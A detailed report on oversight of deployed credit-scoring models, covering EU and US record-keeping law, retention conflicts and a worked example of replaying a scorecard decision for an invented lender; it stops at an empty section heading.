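# Audit trails and trade-off reporting for oversight of deployed credit-scoring models

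## How a deployed credit model decides, and what overseeing it involves

Credit scoring estimates how likely a new applicant is to fall behind on a loan, based on the records of earlier borrowers. A credit model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose output a lender uses to approve or decline an application, or to price the loan. Once in daily use, the model can go wrong in ways that no single applicant or employee can see. The mix of applicants may change, a data feed may break, the forecasts may drift away from what borrowers do, or the lender may refuse one group of people more often than it can justify. The people responsible for noticing these problems work mostly from records, so what they can correct depends a good deal on the audit trail (the time-ordered store of decisions, model changes, approvals and human interventions) and on whether anyone recorded what the lender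 gave up by choosing one model over another.

### From application to repayment

When people apply for a credit card or a small loan, they give the lender their income, their job, how long they have held it, and whether they rent or own their home. The lender's system automatically fetches more data about them from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment histories from many lenders. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, describes this process in its handbook on credit card lending.

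Credit bureau data can be wrong in ways that are hard to guess. *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 guide for examiners at the FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises banks in the US, gives the example of some banks that did not report their customers' credit limits to the bureaus. A scoring model may then substitute the customer's highest past balance for the missing limit, which makes the customer seem to be using more of their available credit than they are and lowers their score. Someone has to check the inputs to find this error, because it can't be detected from the score alone.

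The system computes features, the model's inputs, from the raw data. In a traditional scorecard, each possible answer, such as owning a home or having recently missed a payment, carries a number of points, and the score is their sum. Developers may begin with hundreds of candidate features and keep the few that best predict repayment. Most models still use regression or decision trees, according to the OCC, while some banks use neural networks or gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. What staff call "the model" is often several models, so two applicants with the same income can be scored by different formulas. The OCC describes a possible set of seven scorecards for one card product: one for people with little credit history, three for people with past arrears and three for people with longer, clean histories.

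A score by itself only ranks applicants. The lender also wants a probability of default, the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period, usually twelve months. Suppose one borrower defaults for every ten who pay at a score of 600, and every additional 20 points halves the odds of default. The probability of default is then 1/11, or 9.1%, at 600, 4.8% at 620, and 2.4% at 640. These percentages are accurate only if they are well calibrated, meaning that predicted default rates match observed ones. Calibration can fail even when the score still ranks borrowers correctly. In an example from the FDIC, a lender using a bureau's chart expects one bad account in twenty at a certain score but gets five in twenty. Borrowers with higher scores may still repay better, but a lender that set its prices from the chart has underestimated defaults at that score fivefold.

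A default probability also depends on how the lender defines default, so probabilities based on different definitions are not comparable. The OCC notes that lenders usually count an account as bad once it is more than 60 or 90 days late, and that prediction periods run from six months to two years.

Lenders apply policy rules in addition to the score. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from 2007, describes systems that automatically approve applications in one score range, automatically decline those in another, and also use facts outside the score, such as a bankruptcy. The cut-off is the score below which the lender declines an application unless a person decides otherwise. Statistics alone cannot determine the cut-off, because lowering it brings in more customers and more defaults, and somebody has to decide how many of each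 the lender will accept. The OCC lists three ways to choose a cut-off, which are to target a number of new accounts, a loss rate, or profit. It thinks the first may be the worst if used alone, because it ignores how the accounts will perform.

Many lenders send applications with borderline scores to a reviewer, who looks at each one individually and may depart from the model's recommendation. The OCC says that most large retail lenders work this way, though at the major card issuers only a small share of applications reaches a person. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by a German research institute, describes the same arrangement as a traffic light. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow means a risk analyst decides. One bank adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until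 a caseworker suggested handling the file manually. A decision that goes against the cut-off is called an override. It is low-side if the reviewer approves an applicant below the cut-off and high-side if the reviewer declines one above it.

A referral band selects applicants whose scores are near the cutoff, who aren't necessarily the ones the model has scored wrongly. Someone with a serious error in their bureau file may score far below the band, and the system will decline them before anyone reviews the case. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists as a common mistake about oversight the belief that automated systems will hand unusual cases to a person.

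How much the human does also varies in practice. For *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank (ECB) talked to 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The banks reported that their models support human decisions except on small retail loans, which they often automate. At some banks, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked. The ECB did not check these accounts. No bank let a model keep learning after deployment, which matters for record-keeping because a given version should return the same score for the same inputs.

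The lender then tells the applicant the result, with whatever reasons the law requires. Fully comparing the model's forecasts with outcomes takes 24 to 36 months for many scoring models, and the OCC warns that waiting that long may be unsafe. Lenders therefore also compare arrears after three, six or nine months with those for loans of the same age in the development data.

The running example in this report is a lender with invented figures that receives 10,000 applications a month. When its model goes live, the scores fall into five bands, each with 20% of applicants (2,000 people). The lender declines the lowest two bands and approves the other three, which gives 6,000 approvals a month before overrides. It will eventually learn how those 6,000 repay, but it will learn almost nothing about the 4,000 it declined, except for any that a reviewer approves after all. Developers try to fill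 this gap with assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved because, as the FDIC points out, lending to them just to find out would cost too much. A model that wrongly rejects good borrowers can therefore keep doing so without the error appearing in the repayment data.

### Who can change what

HIIG found that several people act at different stages of lending, whereas the phrase "human in the loop" suggests one person watching one machine. The usual division of roles is roughly as follows, though titles vary and one person at a small lender may hold two of the roles.

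| Role | Works mainly from | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Past applications and repayments | Features, method and definition of default; later, a recalibrated or rebuilt model |
| Validator | Model documentation, test results, observed outcomes | Whether the model passes, and under what limits or corrections |
| Reviewer | One application and its score | The decision on that application |
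| Risk committee | Reports on approvals, losses and exceptions | The cut-off, the policy rules, which model is in use |
| Internal audit | Policies and samples of other people's work | Practices, through findings that management has to answer |
| Supervisor | The bank's own documents and samples of its loans | Practices, by requiring the bank to correct or stop them |

Validators have a delicate job because they must find fault with colleagues' work. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the FDIC and the OCC, calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get something changed. Without that standing, nobody acts on the validator's reports. The guidance is not binding. It replaced the agencies' 2011 guidance, and the OCC also withdrew its 1997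 guidance on credit scoring in its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The older FDIC and OCC manuals are therefore better evidence of how lending works than of what US supervisors now expect.

Internal auditors judge whether the validator's testing was rigorous and whether staff followed the policy, generally without repeating the tests. According to the FDIC, supervisory examiners test a bank's validation by reviewing parts of it, and do not validate models themselves. The FDIC also reports that regulators have made banks stop issuing several cards to the same customer where management lacked the tools and reports to manage the practice.

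Nobody in this chain sees all of it. HIIG reports that neither individuals nor institutions had a complete overview of the automated process, and some of the bank employees in its interviews could not say whether the system in front of them ran on fixed rules or on AI. (Mostly it was fixed rules, in German lending at least.)

### Monitoring, intervention and the three layers

Human oversight of a credit model means monitoring what it does against a benchmark and intervening when the comparison shows a risk. This is the core of the definition that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They add that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that particular people are assigned the task and trained for it, and that it often involves several people and organisations. They call it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

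The EDPS defines oversight in similar terms but concentrates on the moment before a decision takes effect, when a person can still stop it. That is too narrow for lending, because a reviewer who sees only borderline files never sees the lowest-scoring applications, and no one can tell from a single file that defaults in a whole score band have doubled. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, which suits lending better. Their examples come from radiology, but the ones below use the invented lender.

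In real-time oversight, a reviewer corrects individual outputs before they do harm. For example, a reviewer might see that an applicant just under the cut-off had a lower income because of parental leave, and approve the application. To do this, the reviewer needs the inputs and some indication of which ones lowered the score. If the system keeps and shows only the score, the reviewer cannot tell a wrongly scored applicant from a poor risk. And if nobody stores the reviewer's reasons, colleagues who later handle similar cases cannot use them.

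Systemic oversight involves reviewing many decisions together and changing the model or the work around it. If borrowers in the lender's middle band default more often than the model predicted, the developer could recalibrate the model, or the risk committee could decline that band as well, which would cut approvals from 6,000 a month to 4,000. The sensible response depends on why defaults rose. To help explain such changes, the OCC wants lenders to keep a chronology log, a dated list of events such as cut-off changes, marketing campaigns and shifts in the economy. A validator needs this log, along with the original score and model version for each loan, to tell whether losses rose because the model became outdated, the economy worsened or an advertisement attracted a different kind of customer.

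Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer might discover that reviewers approve below-cut-off applicants from one group far more often than equally scored applicants from another, and halt such overrides until written criteria exist. The OCC treats excessive overrides as a possible sign of illegal discrimination. The officer could not find this pattern from a list of approvals alone, because an override looks like an ordinary approval unless someone recorded who made it and why. Gaube and colleagues define this layer of oversight as real-time monitoring, which seems too strict. In their own example, a hospital's compliance officer orders a model to be retrained in response to patient reports, and in lending a pattern of unequal treatment appears only after many cases.

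People at different layers of oversight also have to share information with each other. A reviewer who sees the same data error every week can correct each file, but only a developer can fix the cause, and the developer needs to know about it first.

This framework grew out of a research seminar in 2025. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not in lending. The trials clarified who was responsible for what (in the hiring case they exposed a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two designated overseers), but they did not measure whether oversight prevented any harm. The framework is most useful here as a list of the points at which oversight can fail. The relevant information may be missing, or the overseer may overlook or misread it. The overseer also needs the authority to act and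 a workable action to take, and few of the banks in the ECB workshops had explicit fallback procedures for a failing AI system. Better records directly address missing information but only partly help with the other problems, and how well reviewers use what they see has to be tested separately.

These people need four kinds of information. Decision records hold the data needed to reconstruct a single credit decision. Trade-off reports cover which model options the lender compared, the expected benefits and drawbacks of each, and who chose one of them and why. Deviation monitoring measures where inputs, scores, outcomes or staff behaviour depart from a stated expectation. Intervention records show what a person changed, why, and how the loan or the model performed afterwards.

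## What the law and supervisors require lenders to record

No single rule in the EU or the US requires a lender to keep a complete audit trail. The duties come from AI law, data protection law, bank supervision and discrimination law, and each covers only the records relevant to its own purpose. A lender can meet all of them and still be unable to show, two years later, why it declined a particular applicant.

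### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. This category does not include systems that score companies. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both. A bank that buys a model also becomes its provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

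Some simple scorecards may fall entirely outside the Act. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, which remain common in credit scoring. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The draft guidelines coincided with the final text of the 2026 amendments, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

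The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, moved their start date for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

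The Act also has a large exception for older models. A system already in service on 2 December 2027 stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also stresses this point. A lender that launches a scorecard in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without taking on any of the duties below. The amendments leave open whether refitting the same features to newer data is a significant change of design. Lenders refit their models fairly often, so this question may matter more to many of them than the date.

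*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. Article 12 lists what logs must contain for remote biometric identification, including who verified each match, but has no such list for credit scoring. On a lenient reading, a timestamp, an application number and a score might be enough, though nobody could reconstruct a decision from them. Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025.

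**Retention.** Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is very short for lending, since the invented lender would hold logs on 60,000 applications but none of the resulting loans would be old enough to test a twelve-month default forecast.

Financial institutions subject to internal governance requirements under EU financial services law keep the logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under that law (Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act). The Act doesn't set a separate retention period in months for this documentation, so a bank has to find the period elsewhere. A credit bureau or technology firm that isn't a regulated financial institution would follow the general rule.

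The Act instead requires providers to keep technical documentation about the model available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. An authority could therefore learn in 2036 how a lender designed a model in 2028, even if the lender had long since deleted the records of everyone it scored in the first year.

**Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

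Article 14 gives reviewers the power to override the model but doesn't require anyone to record that they used it. The Act's closest requirement is an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which a lender must make before it first uses a credit-scoring system. The assessment must describe the oversight measures, the specific risks to particular groups, and what the lender will do if those risks occur, including how people can complain. The lender must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The assessment covers only planned oversight, so a lender could complete it without counting any overrides.

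Providers must collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, according to the amended text on its *Article 72* page. Financial institutions that already have a monitoring system may build the required monitoring into it if the result protects people equally well.

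The monitoring duty in Article 72 formally began on 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. However, the rules that classify a credit model as high-risk are among those postponed, so the duty seems not to apply to credit models until December 2027.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Under another special rule for banks, given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, complying with financial governance rules counts as fulfilling "the monitoring obligation". The rule covers only monitoring, so a bank would be unwise to assume that it also removes the duty to suspend a dangerous model.

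Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to describe its decisions about "any possible tradeoff" in the technical solutions it adopted to meet the high-risk requirements. Those requirements include data governance, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A lender therefore has to document a decision to accept slightly less accurate predictions to correct a bias, or to choose a simpler model so that reviewers can interpret it. The duty does not seem to cover commercial choices, such as setting a lower cut-off that brings in more customers and more defaults, or choosing between two models that meet the requirements equally well but differ in profit. The annex also requires test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, with metrics for potentially discriminatory effects and the accuracy for particular groups.

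**Data for bias tests.** A lender cannot measure how its model treats ethnic minorities, for example, unless it knows or estimates who belongs to them, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process it to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, in a new Article 4a that already applies. A lender may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control and document access to it, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias has been corrected, and record why the processing was strictly necessary.

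For deployers this is only a permission, and Article 4a states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. Article 10 requires providers to look for bias, so a bank that builds its own model can't rely on Article 4a to avoid testing for it.

### How banking supervisors fit this to existing rules

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for banks in the EU, published a comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions but expected that banks would need to do some work to integrate the two. Much of the overlap is in quality management, documentation and monitoring, where the Act lets banks rely at least partly on their existing arrangements.

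The EBA found no targeted derogation for human oversight. In the consolidated text, the articles on quality management, documentation, logs and monitoring each have a paragraph for financial institutions, but Article 14, on human oversight, does not. A bank therefore can't rely on its general governance rules alone, and has to show that the people overseeing its credit model can do what Article 14 lists.

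Supervisors are taking an interest in this before the duty applies. According to Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, the EBA was meeting national authorities in May 2026 to make sure that bankers adequately oversee processes that AI increasingly handles (Insurance Journal, *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, 2026).

### What an EU lender must be able to explain afterwards

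Data protection law gives declined applicants rights that lenders can honour only if they keep good records. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Lenders may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the applicant explicitly consents. Lenders that rely on a contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

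In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling rejected an argument credit bureaus could make for years, that they only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The case involved a woman who asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, how it had calculated her score after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and cited trade secrecy.

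A lender whose employees review scores might argue that people make its decisions. Whether that argument is legally sound depends on how often and why reviewers depart from the score. The lender can show this only if it has kept records of both the overrides and the cases where reviewers agreed with the model.

In February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22 on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data about them would have changed the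 result.

Suppose a lender with a cut-off of 620 declines an applicant who scored 605. The lender could explain that the applicant would have scored 625 without one missed payment. To work this out a year later, staff need the inputs, model version and cut-off used in the original decision. Current bureau data or a newer model could produce a different score, so an explanation based on either might not fit the original decision.

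The duty to explain a decision still applies when trade secrets are involved. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. The lender therefore needs a record detailed enough for the authority or court to review, even if the applicant receives only a short explanation.

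The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for consumer loans. It gives people a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data. They can ask for a clear explanation, state their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22, this one applies even if the decision isn't solely automated, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result.

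### Model risk guidance in the United States

US bank supervisors treat the same models mainly as a financial risk. Their April 2026 guidance (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, successor to SR 11-7 from 2011) defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so it is a poor guide to what the lender owes a declined applicant.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It also covers smaller banks that rely on many complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

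The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a chatbot that collects applicants' documents, because the agencies consider these technologies novel and fast-changing. It covers other machine learning, such as a gradient-boosting model that scores card applicants. It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software not based on statistical or economic theory. A rule that automatically refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy would therefore probably not count as a model, although it may decline as many people as the scoring model does.

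SR 26-2 describes good monitoring practice in general terms. Banks compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and if errors persist beyond thresholds the banks have set, they consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. How often they monitor the model depends on its importance and on the arrival of new data. If the business need is urgent, a bank may use a model before finishing its validation, but the agencies suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely.

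In its two-sentence paragraph on documentation, the guidance states that adequate records help a bank keep operating, track recommendations, responses and exceptions, and repair faulty models. It does not list required documents, set a retention period or include an equivalent to the AI Act's duty on trade-offs, though validators are expected to assess and document key modelling choices and assumptions. It describes a model inventory, a central register of the models a bank is developing or using, as common industry practice.

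The advice on models bought from vendors is more useful. A vendor may keep its code, data or method secret, but the bank still has to understand the model's design and development data, check its results against actual outcomes, and document and justify any changes it makes to suit its own business. A bank that cannot get the code can at least store the inputs it sends to the vendor and the outputs it receives.

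SR 26-2 covers models of every kind and has no section on credit scoring. The 1997 bulletin that the OCC withdrew at the same time was specifically about credit scoring and had an appendix on safety and compliance issues. In April 2026, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

### Reasons for refusal and discrimination law in the United States

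The binding US rules on recording individual decisions are older and have little to do with AI. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and applies to lenders of every size, including nonbanks. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or explain that the applicant may ask for them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

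The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be the ones that actually led to the refusal, so a lender with a complex model needs a way to identify them for each applicant. For consumer credit, the lender must keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice of refusal for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. If the lender learns that it is under investigation, it must keep these records until the matter ends. The 25-month period is over four times the AI Act's minimum for logs, but only just within the OCC's 24 to 36 months for comparing forecasts with outcomes. Regulation B doesn't mention the version of the model or the cut-off in force when the decision was made.

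The law is less clear about what a US lender needs to record about differences between groups. Regulation B has long recognised disparate impact, under which a neutral policy can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended this. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed removing this liability. Under the proposed text, a lender would have much less reason to document that it had looked for a less discriminatory model. Anyone deciding which records to keep needs to check whether the regulation now in force contains that text.

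Other laws give lenders a reason to keep such evidence in either case. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, in 2015, and states can bring their own cases. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

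Testing for such differences is hard because, outside mortgages, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking consumers about their race, religion or national origin. Article 4a of the AI Act does give EU lenders a narrow route to such data.

| Matter | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding: GDPR now, AI Act high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Regulation B is binding; SR 26-2 is not |
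| Lenders covered | AI Act: any lender that scores natural persons with an AI system, apart from older unchanged systems | Regulation B: all creditors; SR 26-2: mainly banks above $30 billion |
| Record of each decision | Automatic logs, with no list of contents for credit | Application, information used and notice of refusal |
| Retention | At least six months for logs, with banks following financial law; ten years for technical documentation | 25 months for consumer credit |
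| Trade-offs | Provider documents those made to meet high-risk requirements | No specific duty; validators document key modelling choices |
| Monitoring | Provider and deployer must monitor; banks may use existing arrangements | Recommended, with thresholds that the bank sets |
| Human oversight | Specific duties, with no exemption for banks | No duty to have a person review single applications |
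| Explanation to applicant | How the lender used the person's data and what it led to | Specific principal reasons for refusal |
| Vendor models | A bank that substantially modifies one becomes its provider | Bank validates and monitors them as far as it can |

EU law focuses more on how a lender built its model and who monitors it, while US rules specify more clearly what the lender must keep on file for each applicant. A small lender could follow Regulation B's list without hiring a lawyer to interpret it.

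### Keeping records and deleting personal data

Reconstructing a decision requires detailed personal data, and the GDPR lets companies keep such data in identifiable form only as long as their purpose requires. People can also ask a lender to erase their data. The lender may refuse if it is legally required to keep the data or needs it to bring or defend a legal claim. The possibility of a future audit does not justify keeping everything indefinitely.

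The AI Act doesn't override these limits. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and *Deployer obligations*, published by the Austrian regulator RTR, interprets the provision this way. The special rule for banks doesn't remove the limits either, because a bank has to identify the financial law that requires it to keep a particular record.

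The Court of Justice applied these limits strictly in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22, decided on the same day as its ruling on SCHUFA's scores. The cases concerned people whom insolvency courts had released from their remaining debts. Germany's public register deleted records of these releases after six months, while SCHUFA kept them for three years. The Court ruled that a credit bureau may not keep such data longer than the public register does. Once both have deleted the data, a lender may hold the only copy of a fact that lowered someone's score, and it needs its own legal ground for keeping it.

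Lenders usually deal with the conflict through a retention schedule, which sets a purpose, a legal ground and a deletion date for each kind of record. They keep the full file on an application for as long as a law requires it or the applicant could still sue, which varies by country. If someone asks for erasure during that time, the lender can delete what it no longer needs, such as marketing data, and restrict access to the rest.

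After that date, a lender can replace names and account numbers with codes and keep the key separately. This lowers the risk of misuse, but the pseudonymised data is still personal data under the GDPR and also needs a deletion date. The lender may keep truly anonymous data without a deletion date, but single credit files are difficult to anonymise because a combination of exact income, occupation and payment history may fit only one person. Making these values less exact protects the applicant, but the stored model will then no longer return the original score.

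Totals are much easier to keep. The invented lender can store, for each month and score band, how many people applied, how many it approved and how many later defaulted. Validators can use these figures for years to check the model's calibration, but not to find out whether it treated a particular applicant correctly. For bias tests, the lender similarly keeps the results, the method and the date, but it deletes the sensitive data as Article 4a requires, so nobody can later rerun a disputed test on the same people.

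The conflict between keeping records and deleting them is hardest to resolve for declined applicants. The invented lender turns away 4,000 people a month and, with no loan to administer, has fewer grounds for keeping their data. But these applicants are the most likely to demand an explanation, and their files are the only evidence if the model has been rejecting good borrowers. A lender that deletes the files early to reduce its privacy risk can no longer find that error. This conflict is milder in the US, because federal law gives applicants no general right to make a lender erase their application, and Regulation B's 25-month retention requirement covers refusals as well as approvals.

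## The decision record

Once a lender knows how long it may keep a credit file, it must decide what the file should contain. The main test of a decision record is replay, in which a validator runs the stored model on the stored inputs and checks that it produces the same score. Even for a scorecard that only adds up points, replay fails if the lender kept the score but lost something used to calculate it.

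### What one record contains

The invented record below adds detail to the earlier example, in which the lender declined an applicant who scored 605 against a cut-off of 620. In this version, a reviewer later approved the loan.

| Part of the record | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Application | No. 48213, €6,000 over 36 months, 9 September 2025, 10:38, entered by employee B12 | Ties the other entries to one request |
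| Inputs from the applicant | 14 months in current job; rents; net income €2,200 a month, payslip on file | Identifies each value, its source and the evidence for it |
| Inputs from the bureau | File of 10:39: one missed payment in 12 months; card balance €1,840 of a €4,000 limit; overdraft €960 of €1,000; loan repayments €506 a month | Preserves a file that the bureau may change |
| Input from a vendor | Fraud score 34, vendor's version 7, 10:39 | Preserves a number the lender cannot recompute |
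| Versions | Scorecard 3.2, feature code 18, scaling table 5, reason method 2 | Lets staff load the same software |
| Scoring attempts | 10:40: income typed as €1,700, score 597. 10:46: income corrected to €2,200, score 605 | Keeps what changed before the final score |
| Score | 605; probability of default 7.8% | Gives replay something to match |
| Rules in force | Rule set 11: decline if fraud score exceeds 80, if bankrupt in past three years, or if score is below 620 | Connects the score to the decision |
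| Result and reasons sent | Declined, 10:46: recent missed payment; high loan repayments for income; short time in job | Fixes what the lender told the applicant |
| Review | Applicant asked for review on 11 September. Reviewer R7 opened the file on 15 September at 14:05, saw the score, the three reasons and the bureau summary, read a bank's letter about a failed direct debit, and approved at 14:19 with the reason "bureau error" | Separates the person's decision from the model's |
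| Outcome | Loan 90177; no payment more than 30 days late after 12 months | Allows a comparison with the forecast |

The lender keeps the bureau's whole response, including an overdraft that the lender's scorecard ignores. If it kept only the calculated features, nobody could later find a mistake in the calculation, such as the mishandled credit limits in the FDIC's example. Each outside input has its own timestamp because several versions of the same fact may exist, and only the version the model used can explain the score.

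A score also means little without its scale. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) describes a scorecard built from data on 10,459 home-equity credit lines. It sets 500 points at good-to-bad odds of 50 to 1, and every 20 points doubles the odds. A score of 605 would mean about one bad account in 1,900 on that scale, but one in 13 on the invented lender's. The scaling table should also state the definition of default, which in the paper was being more than 90 days overdue at any point within 24 months.

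The reasons sent to the applicant come from a separate calculation, which needs its own version number. For a machine-learning model, the lender has to choose a method for this calculation, and Bücker and colleagues describe two common ones. SHAP divides a prediction among the features so that the parts add up to the whole. LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complex one around a single applicant, and its parts don't add up in this way. The two methods could rank the reasons for the same refusal differently. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which covers AI agents in consumer finance, argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to reconstruct the reasons that US lenders must give.

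The outcome arrives months later from the loan administration system, so the decision record needs the loan number to link it to the outcome. The outcome field stays empty for nearly all declined applicants.

### Replaying the decision

To replay the automatic decision, a validator loads scorecard 3.2 and feature code 18 and feeds in the stored inputs.

| Feature | Value | Points | Highest possible |
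|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 500 | 500 |
| Time in current job | 14 months | 18 | 30 |
| Housing | Rents | 12 | 20 |
| Loan repayments as a share of income | €506 of €2,200, or 23% | 25 | 40 |
| Missed payments in 12 months | 1 | 15 | 35 |
| Share of card limit in use | €1,840 of €4,000, or 46% | 35 | 45 |
| **Total** | | **605** | |

On the lender's scale (odds of 10 to 1 at 600 points, doubling every 20), the odds at 605 are 10 × 2^(5/20), or 11.9 to 1, which gives a probability of default of 1/12.9, or 7.8%. Next the validator applies rule set 11. The fraud score is under 80 and the file contains no bankruptcy, but the credit score of 605 is below 620, so the result is a decline. The lender's reason method ranks features by how many points the applicant lost compared with the best possible answer. The missed payment lost 20 points, the loan repayments 15 and the short time in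 the job 12, which matches the letter.

The validator can replay the decision only up to that point, because nobody can rerun the reviewer's judgment. To check the approval made six days later, the validator can only read the record of what the reviewer saw, did and wrote.

Suppose the lender had not kept the bureau's response, so the validator fetches a new one. The bureau deleted the missed payment in November 2025, so that feature now earns 35 points instead of 15. The score comes out at 625, and the lender appears to have declined an applicant who passed.

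Changed feature code can cause similar errors. Version 19 of the invented code counts overdrafts together with cards, so the applicant is using €2,800 of €5,000, or 56%, which earns 25 points instead of 35. With the right bureau file and the wrong code, the score is 595. With the wrong file and the wrong code, the score is 615 and the result is a decline, as in the original. A test that compared only decisions would miss both mistakes, so validators should also compare the score and every feature value.

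A lender may be unable to rerun a vendor's score. If the vendor has retired version 7 of its fraud score, the lender can confirm that it received a score of 34 and applied its own rule correctly, but it can't check whether the score was right. The lender therefore has to keep the score as it does its other inputs.

Undocumented rules are the hardest of these failures to diagnose. Say another applicant scored 652 and the system still declined. Replaying the decision produces an approval, and the validator eventually learns that, during a wave of fraud, an employee added a temporary rule to the application form and never entered it in the rule set. In software security, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a filter that blocks malicious requests to AI systems and found that its actual decision rule differed from the one its developers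 had described. The actual rule refused some of the first 48 requests and none afterwards, and identical inputs got different results depending on when they arrived. The auditors also couldn't check the blocking threshold, because the system had not logged the score it applied to. Lenders also have rules that depend on the order of applications. If a rule refuses the fourth application from one address in a week, the record must include the count at that moment, because the application's own data won't show it.

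The results of complex models can also be hard to reproduce exactly. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) points out that XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting, can give different results on different hardware or with different compilers. The paper is about training, where this variation is a good reason to store the finished model rather than plan to retrain it. For scoring, the lender can state in advance how large a difference it will accept, though even a tenth of a point may reverse a decision close to the cut-off.

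*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, proposes that auditors replay a sample of decisions and report how often the results match and why some don't. This would suit lending well. A hypothetical lender that makes 10,000 decisions a month could replay 200 of them. If all 200 matched, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the month's records would fail, though that could still mean about 150 failures.

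### Records of what people did

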